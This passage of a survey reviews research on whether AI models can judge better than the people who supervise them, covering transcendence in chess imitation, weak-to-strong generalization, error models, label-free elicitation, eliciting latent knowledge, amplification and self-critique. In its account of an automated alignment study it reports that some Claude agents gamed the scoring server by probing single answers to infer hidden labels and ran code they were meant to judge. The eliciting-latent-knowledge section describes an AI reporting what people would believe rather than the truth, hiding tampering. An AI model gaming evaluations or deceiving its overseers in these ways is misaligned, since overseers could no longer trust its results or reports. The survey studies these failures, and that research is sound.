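They first prove that exact imitation can't achieve this if each expert is equally likely to have produced any answer in the data. A perfect imitator then gives each answer the average of the probabilities that the experts give it. With k experts whose average scores are R₁ to Rₖ, its own average score is

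(R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k

The imitator's performance is an average of the experts' performance, so at least one expert does as well or better. This result is close to Christiano's limit, but it applies only when the model samples its answers in proportion to their probabilities.

A model's temperature controls how it samples answers. At a temperature of 1, it samples answers in proportion to the probabilities it assigns them. Near 0, it almost always gives the likeliest answer. Zhang and colleagues prove that a low enough temperature produces transcendence, meaning the model outperforms the best expert in its training data, exactly when its likeliest answers score better on average than that expert.

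Suppose two doctors see many patients with the same disease. Each names the right disease 40 percent of the time. Otherwise, the first says flu and the second says migraine. A model that imitates both gives the right diagnosis 40 percent probability, flu 30 percent and migraine 30 percent. At a temperature of 1, it is right 40 percent of the time, like the doctors. Near 0, it almost always picks the most probable diagnosis, so it is almost always right, although each doctor is usually wrong.

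If both doctors mistake the disease for flu, lowering the temperature makes the model worse. The model gives flu a probability of 60 percent, so at a temperature near 0 it outputs flu every time and is always wrong.

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained several chess models, each with about 50 million weights. Like Karvonen's, these learned only to predict the next character in Lichess game records, without seeing the rules or a picture of the board. One model learned only from games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish at three levels of difficulty, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

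At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached ratings of about 1500, well above every player in their training data. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass the players in its training data.

To find where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues also used Stockfish to evaluate the moves of the model trained on the weakest players. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per position on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder at a key moment. If each player blunders differently, the model gives each blunder little probability and avoids it by choosing the most likely move.

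Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed to improve because its training games were less varied. They say a 1000-rated player resembles "a noisy 1500 rated player", but a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a noisy 2000-rated one. They measured how evenly players spread their choices over the legal moves in a position, and found that the choices became less evenly spread as the rating limit rose. They could measure this only in positions that occurred more than 100 times in their sample, which excludes most of the middle of the game, and they compared only three sets of games. All three models had the same design, so the third may also have reached the limit of what a small program can do without seeing the board.

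The Maia chess programs provide separate evidence. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, by Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, describes nine versions, each trained to predict the moves of players at one level from 1100 to 1900. It reports that every version plays above the level it was trained on, and compares playing the lowest version to playing "a committee of 1100-rated players", whose individual mistakes tend to average out. On Lichess, that version has been rated 1446 in fast (blitz) games and 1605 in slower ones. Ratings at different speeds aren't directly comparable, but both are hundreds of points above the level of the players it was trained on.

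Both projects show that a model trained by imitation can surpass everyone in its data without outcome rewards or an explicit account of human mistakes. Choosing the most likely move does assume that the most common choice is usually right, and this assumption serves as an error model on the broad reading. Zhang and colleagues also point out that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't. Their models reached a level that is ordinary for human players.

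### Three ways to surpass the people in the data

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a model can surpass all its teachers. Each requires something different of the training data.

| Type | How the model surpasses its teachers | What the data must be like |
|---|---|---|
| Skill denoising | It gives the answer on which many imperfect teachers most often agree | The teachers make different mistakes |
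| Skill selection | It answers each question as the right specialist would | Specialists write more about a subject than people who know less about it |
| Skill generalization | It combines facts that no single teacher knows together | The facts share a structure, and the data contain enough varied examples of combining them |

To test these conditions, Abreu and colleagues built a network of facts about invented people, places and things, so that their models couldn't have learned the answers beforehand. They simulated experts who each held some correct beliefs and some wrong ones, and generated text from each expert's beliefs. They then trained language models on the text and had them complete facts.

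In the denoising experiment, the experts made their mistakes independently. When each of 100 experts knew only 20 percent of the facts, a model at temperature 0 answered more than 80 percent of the questions correctly. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the individual experts, as the proof by Zhang and colleagues predicts. The model could do better at temperature 0 because the wrong answers were scattered. If 20 of 100 experts give the right answer and the other 80 give dozens of different wrong ones, the right answer is still the most common.

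Abreu and colleagues accept that people who know little about a subject often share misconceptions, so they don't expect denoising to work everywhere. Skill selection can still work if the people with the misconception seldom write about the subject. Suppose 95 doctors in a hospital believe a myth about heart disease and five cardiologists know it is false. If each of the 95 writes one note on the subject and each cardiologist writes 50, the notes contain the right answer 250 times and the myth 95 times. A model that gives the most likely answer would then be right, even though the doctors would vote 95 to 5 for the myth.

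Selection can work even at a temperature of 1. Suppose a test is half medical questions and half legal ones. A doctor answers 90 percent of the medical questions correctly and 30 percent of the legal ones, and a lawyer does the reverse, so each scores 60 percent overall. If the doctor writes 90 percent of the medical text and the lawyer writes 90 percent of the legal text, an exact imitator scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84 percent in both fields. This doesn't contradict the earlier proof, which assumes that all the experts are equally likely to answer any question. Abreu and colleagues prove that for two experts, exact imitation can surpass both only if the expert who is better on a question also tends to be more likely to have written about it.

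In their selection experiment, Abreu and colleagues divided the network into 5,000 areas of knowledge. Each expert knew only 1 or 10 percent of the facts, and the experiment varied how strongly experts kept to what they knew. With enough experts, the models came close to perfect accuracy, and they did better the more the experts kept to their own areas. But each expert's wrong beliefs seem to have been generated separately, so the experiment supports the value of specialists but doesn't show that they can outweigh a misconception that everyone else shares.

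Selection also fits the disputed sense of "exceed" least well of the types, because the model in the example still does worse than the doctor on medicine and worse than the lawyer on law.

Generalizing by combining facts from different experts is harder. If one expert knows that a drug blocks a certain protein and another knows that the protein causes a disease, a model that learned from both could conclude that the drug might treat the disease. Abreu and colleagues tested this with questions that required two linked facts from different experts. They trained a model with a billion weights on the single facts and on 80,000 linked pairs in which one expert knew both facts. The model learned nearly all the single facts but answered only 34 percent of the new questions correctly, compared with 20 percent for a simple guessing rule. Training on several rewordings of the single facts raised this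 to 37 percent.

Accuracy rose above 60 percent when the model wrote out the intermediate step, such as the protein's name, before answering. Each step is then a question that some expert in the training data can answer, so the model can generalize by selecting one expert answer after another. This helps explain why models that reason in writing can reach conclusions that nobody in their training data stated.

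Abreu and colleagues say that their framework leaves out a fourth type, skill discovery. This presumably means learning to do something that isn't in the data, even as parts to combine. Silver and Sutton care most about this type when they call for learning from experience.

### When most people are wrong

A simple vote shows how far denoising can go when some errors are random and others are shared. Suppose 101 people answer a set of yes-or-no questions. On 80 percent of the questions, each person is right with a probability of 65 percent. On the other 20 percent, which mislead most people, each is right with a probability of only 30 percent. Apart from this, they make their mistakes independently. One person's average score is

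0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.58

The majority scores better, but only up to a point.

| Number of voters | Majority right on ordinary questions | Majority right on misleading questions | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 30% | 58% |
| 3 | 72% | 22% | 62% |
| 11 | 85% | 8% | 70% |
| 101 | 99.9% | Almost 0% | 80% |
| A million | 100% | 0% | 80% |

With 101 voters, majority voting removes nearly all the random error, and adding more people can't raise the score above 80 percent. The majority does worse than an individual on the misleading questions, because the few people who answer them correctly are outvoted. A model that always gives the most likely answer would behave like this majority. It would score higher overall than any of the people it learned from, but it would be wrong more often than any of them on the misleading fifth of the questions.

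An overall score hides this pattern, and the model's confidence might not reveal it either. An accurate imitator gives the majority answer a probability of 65 percent on the ordinary questions and 70 percent on the misleading ones, where the majority is wrong. Someone who relied on the model only when its probability was high would therefore rely on it for the misleading questions and not the ordinary ones.

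The limit applies only when there are two possible answers. If 30 percent of people gave the right answer and the rest split evenly among ten wrong ones, each wrong answer would get only 7 percent. When a diagnosis has many possible answers, the most common one can therefore be right even if most doctors are wrong, as long as those doctors don't favor the same wrong answer.

Averaging numerical estimates has a similar limit. If the errors of n people all have the same variance and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is

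variance of one person's error × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If doctors' errors in estimating a patient's chance of surviving have a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.3, averaging 100 doctors' estimates leaves about 31 percent of the variance of a single doctor's error, and averaging a million still leaves 30 percent. Some correlation seems likely, because the doctors probably learned from the same textbooks and saw similar patients.

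### Which mistakes a model repeats

Chess programs trained to imitate people keep many shared human mistakes even when they play better than the people they learned from. Anderson and colleagues report that when a person makes a terrible blunder, such as losing a queen, one of these programs, Maia, predicts the exact move more than a quarter of the time. This is far more often than chance, since chess positions often have dozens of legal moves. They suggest the programs could be used to show players which of their mistakes were predictable and which were more random.

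Some of these mistakes are common only at certain skill levels. In one position, the Maia versions predict that players rated below about 1500 choose a tempting but wrong pawn move. A model trained on those players would learn that the wrong move is the most likely one, so having it always choose the most likely move wouldn't remove the mistake. The model could avoid the mistake if it learned from stronger players, or if it could tell strong players from weak ones and copy the strong ones.

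Players at different levels also have a lot in common. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) reports that the version of Maia trained on 1900-rated players predicted 46 percent of the moves of 1100-rated players. No version of the two strongest chess programs tested exceeded 46 percent at any human level. When the researchers let Maia search ahead before it moved, as the strongest programs do, it became worse at predicting people. Calculating leads a program away from human errors, which makes it a better player but a worse imitator, as AlphaGo Zero's comparison with its human-trained rival showed.

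Language models also reproduce human biases, at least when they are small. Mistral-7B failed most of Horter and colleagues' bias questions even before they trained it on biased reviewers, although a version of it could usually tell which of two answers was biased.

In theory, a larger model could repeat shared human errors more or less often than a smaller one. Suppose 60 percent of the texts that discuss a question repeat a popular myth and 40 percent give the correct answer. A very small model may learn neither. A larger one learns the frequencies, and at a low temperature it repeats the myth every time. A still larger one may also learn which kinds of text are reliable, but it should still repeat the myth when it predicts the writing of an author who believes it.

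A model's size alone therefore doesn't determine which errors it makes. A large model's behavior is also hard to predict when it learns from a supervisor who believes a myth, because the model may already have learned the correction. In moral dilemmas, there may be no ground truth to show which common reaction is mistaken.

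## Whether a capable model copies its supervisor's errors

A model that has read most of the medical literature may have learned why a common myth about heart disease is false. If a hospital fine-tunes it on the diagnoses of a doctor who believes the myth, the model could learn to repeat the myth, since that fits the labels best. Or it could learn only that its task is to diagnose heart disease, and use what it learned from the literature to do so. The second outcome would be an example of weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels ends up more accurate than the supervisor.

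### A small model in the supervisor's place

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a way to study whether people could supervise models far more capable than themselves. No such models existed, so they used a small language model in place of the human supervisor. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, errors included. They also fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels to find the highest accuracy it could reach (the ceiling).

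The performance gap recovered measures how much of the distance from the supervisor to the ceiling the student covers:

(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

Suppose the supervisor is right 60 percent of the time, a student trained on the supervisor's labels is right 75 percent of the time, and the same student trained on correct labels is right 90 percent of the time. The student has recovered 15 of the 30 points between 60 and 90, for a score of 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that does as well as it would with correct labels scores 1.

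The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computing power in pre-training as the smallest. On 22 language datasets, covering subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was about as good as GPT-2, a model from 2019. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40 percent of the gap when the supervisor was slightly smaller than they were, and almost none when it was very small.

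The weakest result was in reward modeling, which means predicting which of several chatbot replies reviewers preferred. Students usually recovered about 10 percent of the gap and almost never more than 20. Reinforcement learning from human feedback depends on this step, so Burns and colleagues concluded that the method will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. Because the "correct" labels in this task were themselves human preferences, even a student that recovered the whole gap would have recovered human judgment from a poor imitation of it, not exceeded it.

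With unlimited training data, a student could fit its supervisor's labels perfectly, copying every error and doing no better than the supervisor. Christiano makes this point in his argument about the lookup table, and Burns and colleagues make it too. Their students outperformed their supervisors because they fitted the labels imperfectly.

The students copied some of their supervisors' errors. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have agreed on some wrong labels. When the supervisor was much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during its first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping each student at its most accurate point would have recovered another 15 percent of the gap, but finding that point requires correct labels. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, even though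 they had more capacity to learn them.

To discourage copying, Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own answer, even when that answer differs from the label. If the label is flu and the student leans toward migraine, ordinary training pulls it toward flu and the extra term pulls it toward migraine. For the largest student and the smallest supervisor, this raised the typical share recovered on language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80, but it made small students slightly worse. The term is a crude error model because it treats the student's disagreement as a sign that the label is wrong, so it would strengthen a myth that the student had learned as well as its supervisor.

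### Which errors the student inherits

How much a student improves on its supervisor depends on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes as well as their number. Burns and colleagues tested this with simple classifiers on science questions. When the supervisor used some of the same features as the student, the student could reproduce its answers and barely improved on it. When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random to produce the same error rate, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When they combined the two kinds of error, the student got rid of the random ones and kept the reproducible ones. Likewise, a model trained on a doctor's notes would tend to copy the errors she makes consistently when tired on night shifts and ignore her occasional slips.

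Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a result of this kind for tasks where the answer is a number. Imagine each possible set of answers as a point, and measure the distance between two points by their average squared difference. The student can reach only some of the points. Training moves it to the reachable point closest to the supervisor's labels. If the true answers are also reachable, and the reachable region is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points), the line from the student to the labels and the line from the student to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. Pythagoras' theorem then gives

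student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

where the misfit is the average squared difference between the student's answers and the labels it trained on. If the supervisor's error is 5 and the student ends up at a distance of 4 from the labels, the student's error is at most 1. The student improves by at least as much as it fails to learn from its supervisor. The region is convex when training adjusts only a model's last layer, which is a common way to fine-tune. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the result to classification, with the loss that developers use for language models.

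The theorem assumes that the student can learn the truth. Otherwise, the student may disagree with its labels because it can't learn the correct part of them.

A very large student may be able to fit all of its supervisor's labels, including the mistakes, and then only stopping training early can keep it from copying them. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, analyzed simple two-layer networks in which the student has unlimited capacity. The student learns the broad pattern in the labels early and the supervisor's particular mistakes later, so it does best if training stops in between. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, the student's error is at best the square of the supervisor's, so a supervisor with an error of 0.1 can't produce a student with an error below 0.01. If training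 never stops, the student reproduces the supervisor. The students of Burns and colleagues went through the same two phases, improving and then getting worse.

### The error that all the supervisors share

A hospital would have several doctors to learn from, and Li and Cai (2026) prove in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that giving the most accurate ones the most weight can be a mistake. In two situations they describe, the supervisors' average squared error is 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

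For the kind of student that Charikar and colleagues studied, the error is a sum of two parts:

student's error = its error with correct labels + the part of the supervisors' error that it can represent

Numbers like these arise if the student would have an error of 2 even with correct labels, and if the supervisors' error of 5 consists of one component of size 4 and another of size 1. A student that can represent only the smaller component then has an error of 2 + 1 = 3, while one that can represent only the larger has an error of 2 + 4 = 6.

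The hospital could look for its doctors' errors by comparing their answers, but this shows only how the doctors differ. Suppose two doctors put a patient's chance of survival at 60 and 70 percent. If the true chance is 65 percent, they are wrong by 5 points in opposite directions, and if it is 45 percent, they are too optimistic by 15 and 25 points. Their estimates differ by 10 points in both cases. Li and Cai point out that one can always add some amount to the truth and subtract it from every supervisor's error without changing any label. Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem has the same form, with a goal and a planner in place of the truth and the errors.

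More patients without known outcomes would not help show whether training on a supervisor's labels reduces error. Li and Cai construct two worlds in which the supervisors, their labels and the unlabeled data are identical. Training on the first supervisor's labels gives a student whose error is 3 lower than that supervisor's in one world and 1 higher in the other. Any procedure that never sees a correct label will, in at least one of these worlds, be wrong at least half the time about whether training helps.

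A small number of correct labels can be enough to decide how much weight to give each of several supervisors, because the labels have to determine fewer unknown quantities than there are supervisors, however large the student is. The proofs cover students whose answers depend linearly on the labels they are trained on, which excludes a language model that adjusts all of its parameters.

These results weaken the 2018 claim in one respect and support it in another. A student can judge better than its supervisors without an account of their mistakes if its capacity, its earlier training or stopping training early keeps it from learning those mistakes. Christiano's argument doesn't cover this case because it assumes a perfect model of what the person does. But developers don't choose which errors the student fails to learn. A language model has read popular human misconceptions thousands of times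 and can easily represent them, so it is likely to inherit them. To remove them, a developer needs some information from outside the labels, as Christiano and Shah held. This can be a modest set of correct answers, which is usually much easier to obtain than a theory of human bias.

### Learning when the supervisor is wrong

A developer who has correct answers for one set of questions can use them to train an error model, then apply it to another set. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict whether a supervisor's answer is right from the supervisor's internal activations. For multiple-choice questions, they trained the network on one benchmark with known answers and applied it to five others. They then trained student models on the answers the network scored as most trustworthy.

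| Student (and supervisor) | Supervisor's accuracy | Student before training | Trained on randomly chosen supervisor answers | Trained on the most trusted answers | Trained on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B (OLMo2-1B) | 43.1% | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-14B (Qwen3-0.6B) | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |

In both rows, the student trained on trusted answers did about as well as the one trained on correct answers. The error model helped the OLMo student a lot but the Qwen student only a little, as Qwen got most of its improvement from unfiltered answers. Both students were far more accurate than their supervisors before any training, so the experiment shows how to improve a student using poor labels but not how a student comes to surpass its supervisor. The error model also worked less well when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice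 questions to chess puzzles. An error model that a hospital fitted to fracture diagnoses might therefore be of little use for its doctors' treatment decisions.

Other methods estimate the supervisor's errors without correct labels. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a study that produced one. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a dataset of chat replies, using a tiny model as the supervisor and a model with 4 billion weights as the student. Their best result recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing results on a forum. They recovered 0.97 of the gap, at a cost of about $18,000.

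The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions to a server for scoring as often as they liked. They were therefore learning from checkable results, which would not work on a question where nobody can compute the score. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full account of the study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, acknowledges that the test data had in effect become data for choosing among methods, so the 0.97 is probably somewhat too high. Some agents also cheated. Some changed a single answer and worked out the correct label from whether the score rose. On a coding task, agents ran the code they were supposed to judge. Anthropic says that it detected and disqualified such entries.

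Tests on new data gave mixed results. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, twice what the human-tuned methods achieved in coding. The second-best method recovered 0.75 in mathematics and made the student worse in coding. The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise.

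The method tried on Sonnet 4 is a learned error model, which had recovered 0.78 of the gap in the original experiment. Before any training, it asks the student which of two replies is better, using several wordings and both orders, and takes a first estimate from the answers. It then estimates how often the supervisor errs on comparisons of that kind, using features such as the supervisor's confidence and the stability of the student's answers, and combines the two estimates by Bayes' rule.

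Suppose the student gives reply A a 70 percent chance of being better than reply B, but the supervisor chose B. If the supervisor is wrong on 10 percent of such comparisons, the chance that A is better falls to 21 percent. If it is wrong on 40 percent, the chance is still 61 percent, so the method overrules the supervisor. The student trains on the revised labels, the method uses its new answers to improve the estimate of the supervisor's errors, and the cycle repeats.

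The method needs no correct labels because it compares the supervisor's opinion with the student's own, so it can find only errors on which the two differ. With Sonnet 4, the student's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and his colleagues suspect they elicited those preferences too crudely, since they asked only for a one-token choice between A and B.

### Labels that predict one another

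If a student model's own judgments can correct its supervisor's errors, a developer could try training it without the supervisor. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) presents internal coherence maximization, which fine-tunes a model on labels the model produced itself.

The method looks for the set of labels that scores highest on

α × (sum over all examples of log P(label | all the other labeled examples)) − (number of contradictions)

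The first part is high if the model can predict each label from the others. Suppose someone labels a hundred solutions to arithmetic problems "true" when the arithmetic is right and "false" when it is wrong. A model that sees 99 of the labeled solutions can predict the last label, because all the labels follow a concept it already has. If the labels followed no rule, it would have to guess at random. Giving every example the same label would also make the labels predictable, so the second part subtracts points for contradictions, such as labeling two different answers to the same problem "true". α sets the relative weight of the two parts.

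Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long. The search starts with a few examples (typically eight) and gives them random labels. It then picks an example, has the model label it in light of the others, and repairs any contradiction this causes. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes keeps the change anyway so that it can recover from a bad start, but it does this less often as the search goes on.

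Wen and Ankner's group compared models trained in this way with models trained on other labels. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Task | Correct or human labels | Labels from GPT-4o | Internal coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem right? | 78.1 (correct) | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 92.0 (correct) | 81.9 | 90.9 |
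| Which of two chatbot replies is better? | 65.5 (human) | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5 (correct) | 77.0 | 79.7 |

For chatbot replies, each training label came from one person, while the test used the majority view of four people. The method could therefore beat the human labels just by avoiding individual people's random errors, as averaging over many people does.

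The blog posts are a clearer case of a model judging better than people. Five annotators read pairs of posts and were right 60 percent of the time, while the model was right about 80 percent of the time, as measured against what the bloggers had reported about themselves. The model used no correct labels, no outcome rewards and no description of the annotators' mistakes. Presumably it learned in pre-training to tell who is writing, an ability of the kind Yudkowsky argued a text predictor would acquire.

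The group also used the method at a larger scale, training a reward model on 5,000 comparisons without human labels and using it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant scored about as well as one whose reward model had learned from Anthropic's human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. But the scores came from another Anthropic reward model, so they measure agreement with the company's existing standard.

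The method can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model. The researchers showed this with pairs of poems, defining the better poem in each pair as the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than chance because the model's concept of a good poem doesn't involve the sun. So a hospital with an unusual policy would still have to tell the model about it.

### When something is more prominent than the truth

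In 2026 Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues investigated which parts of the method account for its gains. Giving the model a few examples with random labels closed 53 to 93 percent of the performance gap between giving it no examples and giving it many correctly labeled ones. The model evidently learned from the examples what kind of question it faced. A simple procedure that used the model's answers from one round as examples for the next, and removed contradictory answers, closed 83 to 100 percent of the gap.

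The result on common misconceptions is weaker than it first appeared, because that benchmark's rule against contradictions used the correct labels. The rule specified which answers to a question were both true or both false, so if a model recognized one of four false answers, the rule could force it to reject the other three. The leak weakens the best evidence that a model without labels can escape an error people share, because this benchmark comes closest to testing that.

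Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the original method. When they ran it on chatbot replies, label accuracy rose to about 75 percent and then fell to about 46. When they used about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, training on correct labels improved by about 10 points, while their own label-free methods gained much less or collapsed. They concluded that many correct labels probably teach a model something new, whereas these methods only bring out what it has already learned.

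In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) looked for conditions in which unsupervised elicitation methods fail. They paired a right and a wrong solution to each mathematics problem and added a character who agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. In another test, models judged whether statements by public figures were factually correct. Nearly every method's labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. Methods that learned from easy questions with known answers had the same problem.

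Canavan and colleagues also tested training data with very few bad examples, and questions that have no definite answer, such as political opinions. No method did well on every test. They warn that such failures could go unnoticed, because people would use these methods where they can't check the answers. They didn't test methods that fine-tune the whole model, so a method like internal coherence maximization might do better.

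Coherence methods favor labels that are easy to predict from one another and don't contradict each other. A false belief has both properties if it is widely held and well supported by other beliefs. Suppose most of the text a model has read wrongly treats a symptom as harmless, and many related statements fit that view. Labels that follow this myth would then score well, and the true labels might score lower.

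### Reporting what people would believe

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, described an earlier and more general form of this problem. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose the plans whose predicted video looks good. Some plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the AI has to represent the tampering in its computations, even though the video doesn't show it, so people want to train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

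Supervisors can train a capable model on easy cases, where they are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two ways the model could learn to answer.

| | Cases that people can judge | Cases that would fool people |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator: reports what the AI's own computations represent | Right | Right |
| Human simulator: reports what a person would conclude from the video | Right | Wrong |

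The training data contain only the cases in the first column, where the simulator and the honest translator give the same answers and so have the same loss. If the people make even one mistake in their labels, the simulator has a lower loss than the translator, because it reproduces the mistake. Christiano and colleagues argue only that nobody can rule out that training would produce the simulator, and they want a training method that would work even in the worst case.

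A hospital could face the same problem with a patient monitor if a sensor slips off and the screen keeps showing the last normal reading. A model that predicts the screen correctly has to represent the slipped sensor. But if it was rewarded in training for agreeing with what nurses conclude from the screen, it might still answer that the patient is stable, so its answers would be no better than the nurses' even though its judgment was better.

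The main reason to doubt that the results of Burns and colleagues will carry over to human supervisors is that human errors may be easier for a model to copy. Their students had never learned to predict the mistakes of small language models, so copying those mistakes was hard. A model trained on human text has had a lot of practice predicting what people will say, including when they are wrong. The finding that larger students copy fewer errors could therefore reverse when the supervisors are people. Burns and colleagues name the ease of copying human errors as one of the two main differences between their experiments and the problem they want to solve.

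The other difference is that their students had probably seen many of the tasks in pre-training, with human-written answers. To test whether this mattered, they used image models pre-trained on pictures without labels. The supervisor, an older image classifier, was right 56.6 percent of the time. The better of the two students reached 64.2 percent when trained on the supervisor's labels and 74.9 percent when trained on correct ones, so it recovered 42 percent of the gap between the supervisor and a student trained on correct labels. A student can therefore draw on skills it did not learn from human answers, but this experiment doesn't address the worry about simulating people, because image models haven't learned to predict what people say.

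*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a way to steer a model away from simulating its supervisors. During training, the model gets a description of an evaluator with each question and learns to produce answers for that evaluator. The evaluators range from careless to careful. After training, the developer describes an ideal evaluator, which is meant to make the model use information that no actual evaluator had. Like Sutskever's suggestion of asking a model what a person of great wisdom would do, this depends on the model extending a pattern beyond its data. If even the best evaluators in the training data believe a myth, the model could extend the pattern to an evaluator who never makes a careless mistake but still believes the myth.

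## Whether self-critique and debate improve judgment without outside answers

A hospital that can't check its diagnoses could try to make each judgment easier for its doctors. A doctor may be unable to tell whether a 40-page treatment plan is sound, but she can probably tell whether one dose in it is right for the patient's weight. If people judge such small steps well, developers could combine those judgments into reliable answers to large questions. Amplification, AI critiques and debate all rest on this idea. They assume only that people almost always get certain small questions right, so they don't need an account of everything people get wrong.

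*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) analyzes a person who questions an AI system and checks its answers. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out a check wrongly. If these rates are 1 and 2 percent, the chance of either error occurring in ten checks is at most 30 percent. The rates must hold regardless of what came earlier in the conversation, because the AI's answers can steer the person toward questions she handles badly.

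### Amplification

In 2018 Christiano and two colleagues proposed amplification, which answers a hard question by combining the answers to easier ones. Suppose a doctor has to decide whether a patient with an irregular heartbeat should take a blood thinner. She has several copies of an AI assistant that answers simple medical questions about as well as she does. She splits the decision into four questions and gives one to each copy (the numbers are invented):

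| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is a stroke within a year without the drug? | 5 percent |
| How likely is a stroke within a year with the drug? | 2 percent |
| How likely is the drug to cause serious bleeding within a year? | 1 percent |
| How bad would serious bleeding be for this patient, compared with a stroke? | Half as bad |

Among 100 such patients, the drug would prevent three strokes and cause one serious bleed, which is half as bad as a stroke, so the doctor recommends the drug. A copy that can't answer its question directly can split it again, for example by asking about the patient's age, blood pressure and earlier strokes.

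Developers then train the assistant to give the combined answer in one step. The assistant is still imitating, but it now imitates the doctor and her helpers, who together can do more than she can alone. In the next round, she takes on a harder question with copies of the improved assistant. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) relates this to "factored cognition", in which a person splits a difficult task into parts that each take a manageable time.

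The doctor can still go wrong by leaving out a question, such as whether the patient often falls. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) points out that amplification relies on people to split up problems, which may not work for problems far beyond human ability. Small mistakes also compound, as they do when a model works through a long solution alone, so amplification needs a way to find the wrong steps.

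### Voting, hints and self-critique

A second attempt can improve a model's answer for three reasons. The model may write many answers and pick the most common one, which removes random errors. Someone may tell the model that its answer is wrong. Or the model may reread its answer and find the mistake without help. Picking the most common answer keeps any error the model makes most of the time, and telling a model that it is wrong requires knowing the right answer. Correcting these frequent errors without outside answers therefore requires a model that can find its own mistakes.

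Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured these effects separately in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. The table shows GPT-3.5's results on school mathematics problems.

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One answer | 75.9% |
| Two rounds of unaided review | 74.7% |
| Up to two rounds of review, which the researchers stopped once the answer was right | 84.3% |
| Three copies discuss their answers (nine answers in all) | 83.0% |
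| Majority vote among nine separate answers | 88.2% |

(For the last two rows the researchers used a slightly different version of GPT-3.5, which solved 76.7 percent with one answer.)

When GPT-3.5 reviewed its own answers without outside help, its accuracy fell slightly. It usually kept its answer, and when it changed one, it was more likely to spoil a right answer than to fix a wrong one. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5 to 89.0 percent. Debate among copies of a model was less accurate than a simple vote over the same number of answers, and Huang and colleagues regard such debate as another way of voting.

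When models reviewed their answers with the help of an answer key, most of the gain came from the key. This is clearest on a set of common-sense questions with five options each. GPT-3.5 got 75.8 percent right at first, 41.8 percent after two rounds of unaided review, and 89.7 percent when researchers used the key to stop the review once the answer was right. It would have reached about 88 percent by guessing among the remaining options each time its answer was wrong.

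A review becomes harder to do well as the model improves. Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, f the share of wrong answers that the review fixes and s the share of right answers that it spoils. The review changes accuracy by

(1 − a) × f − a × s

If a model is right 90 percent of the time, a review that makes 5 percent of its right answers wrong lowers its accuracy by 4.5 points. The review must correct 45 percent of the wrong answers to offset that loss.

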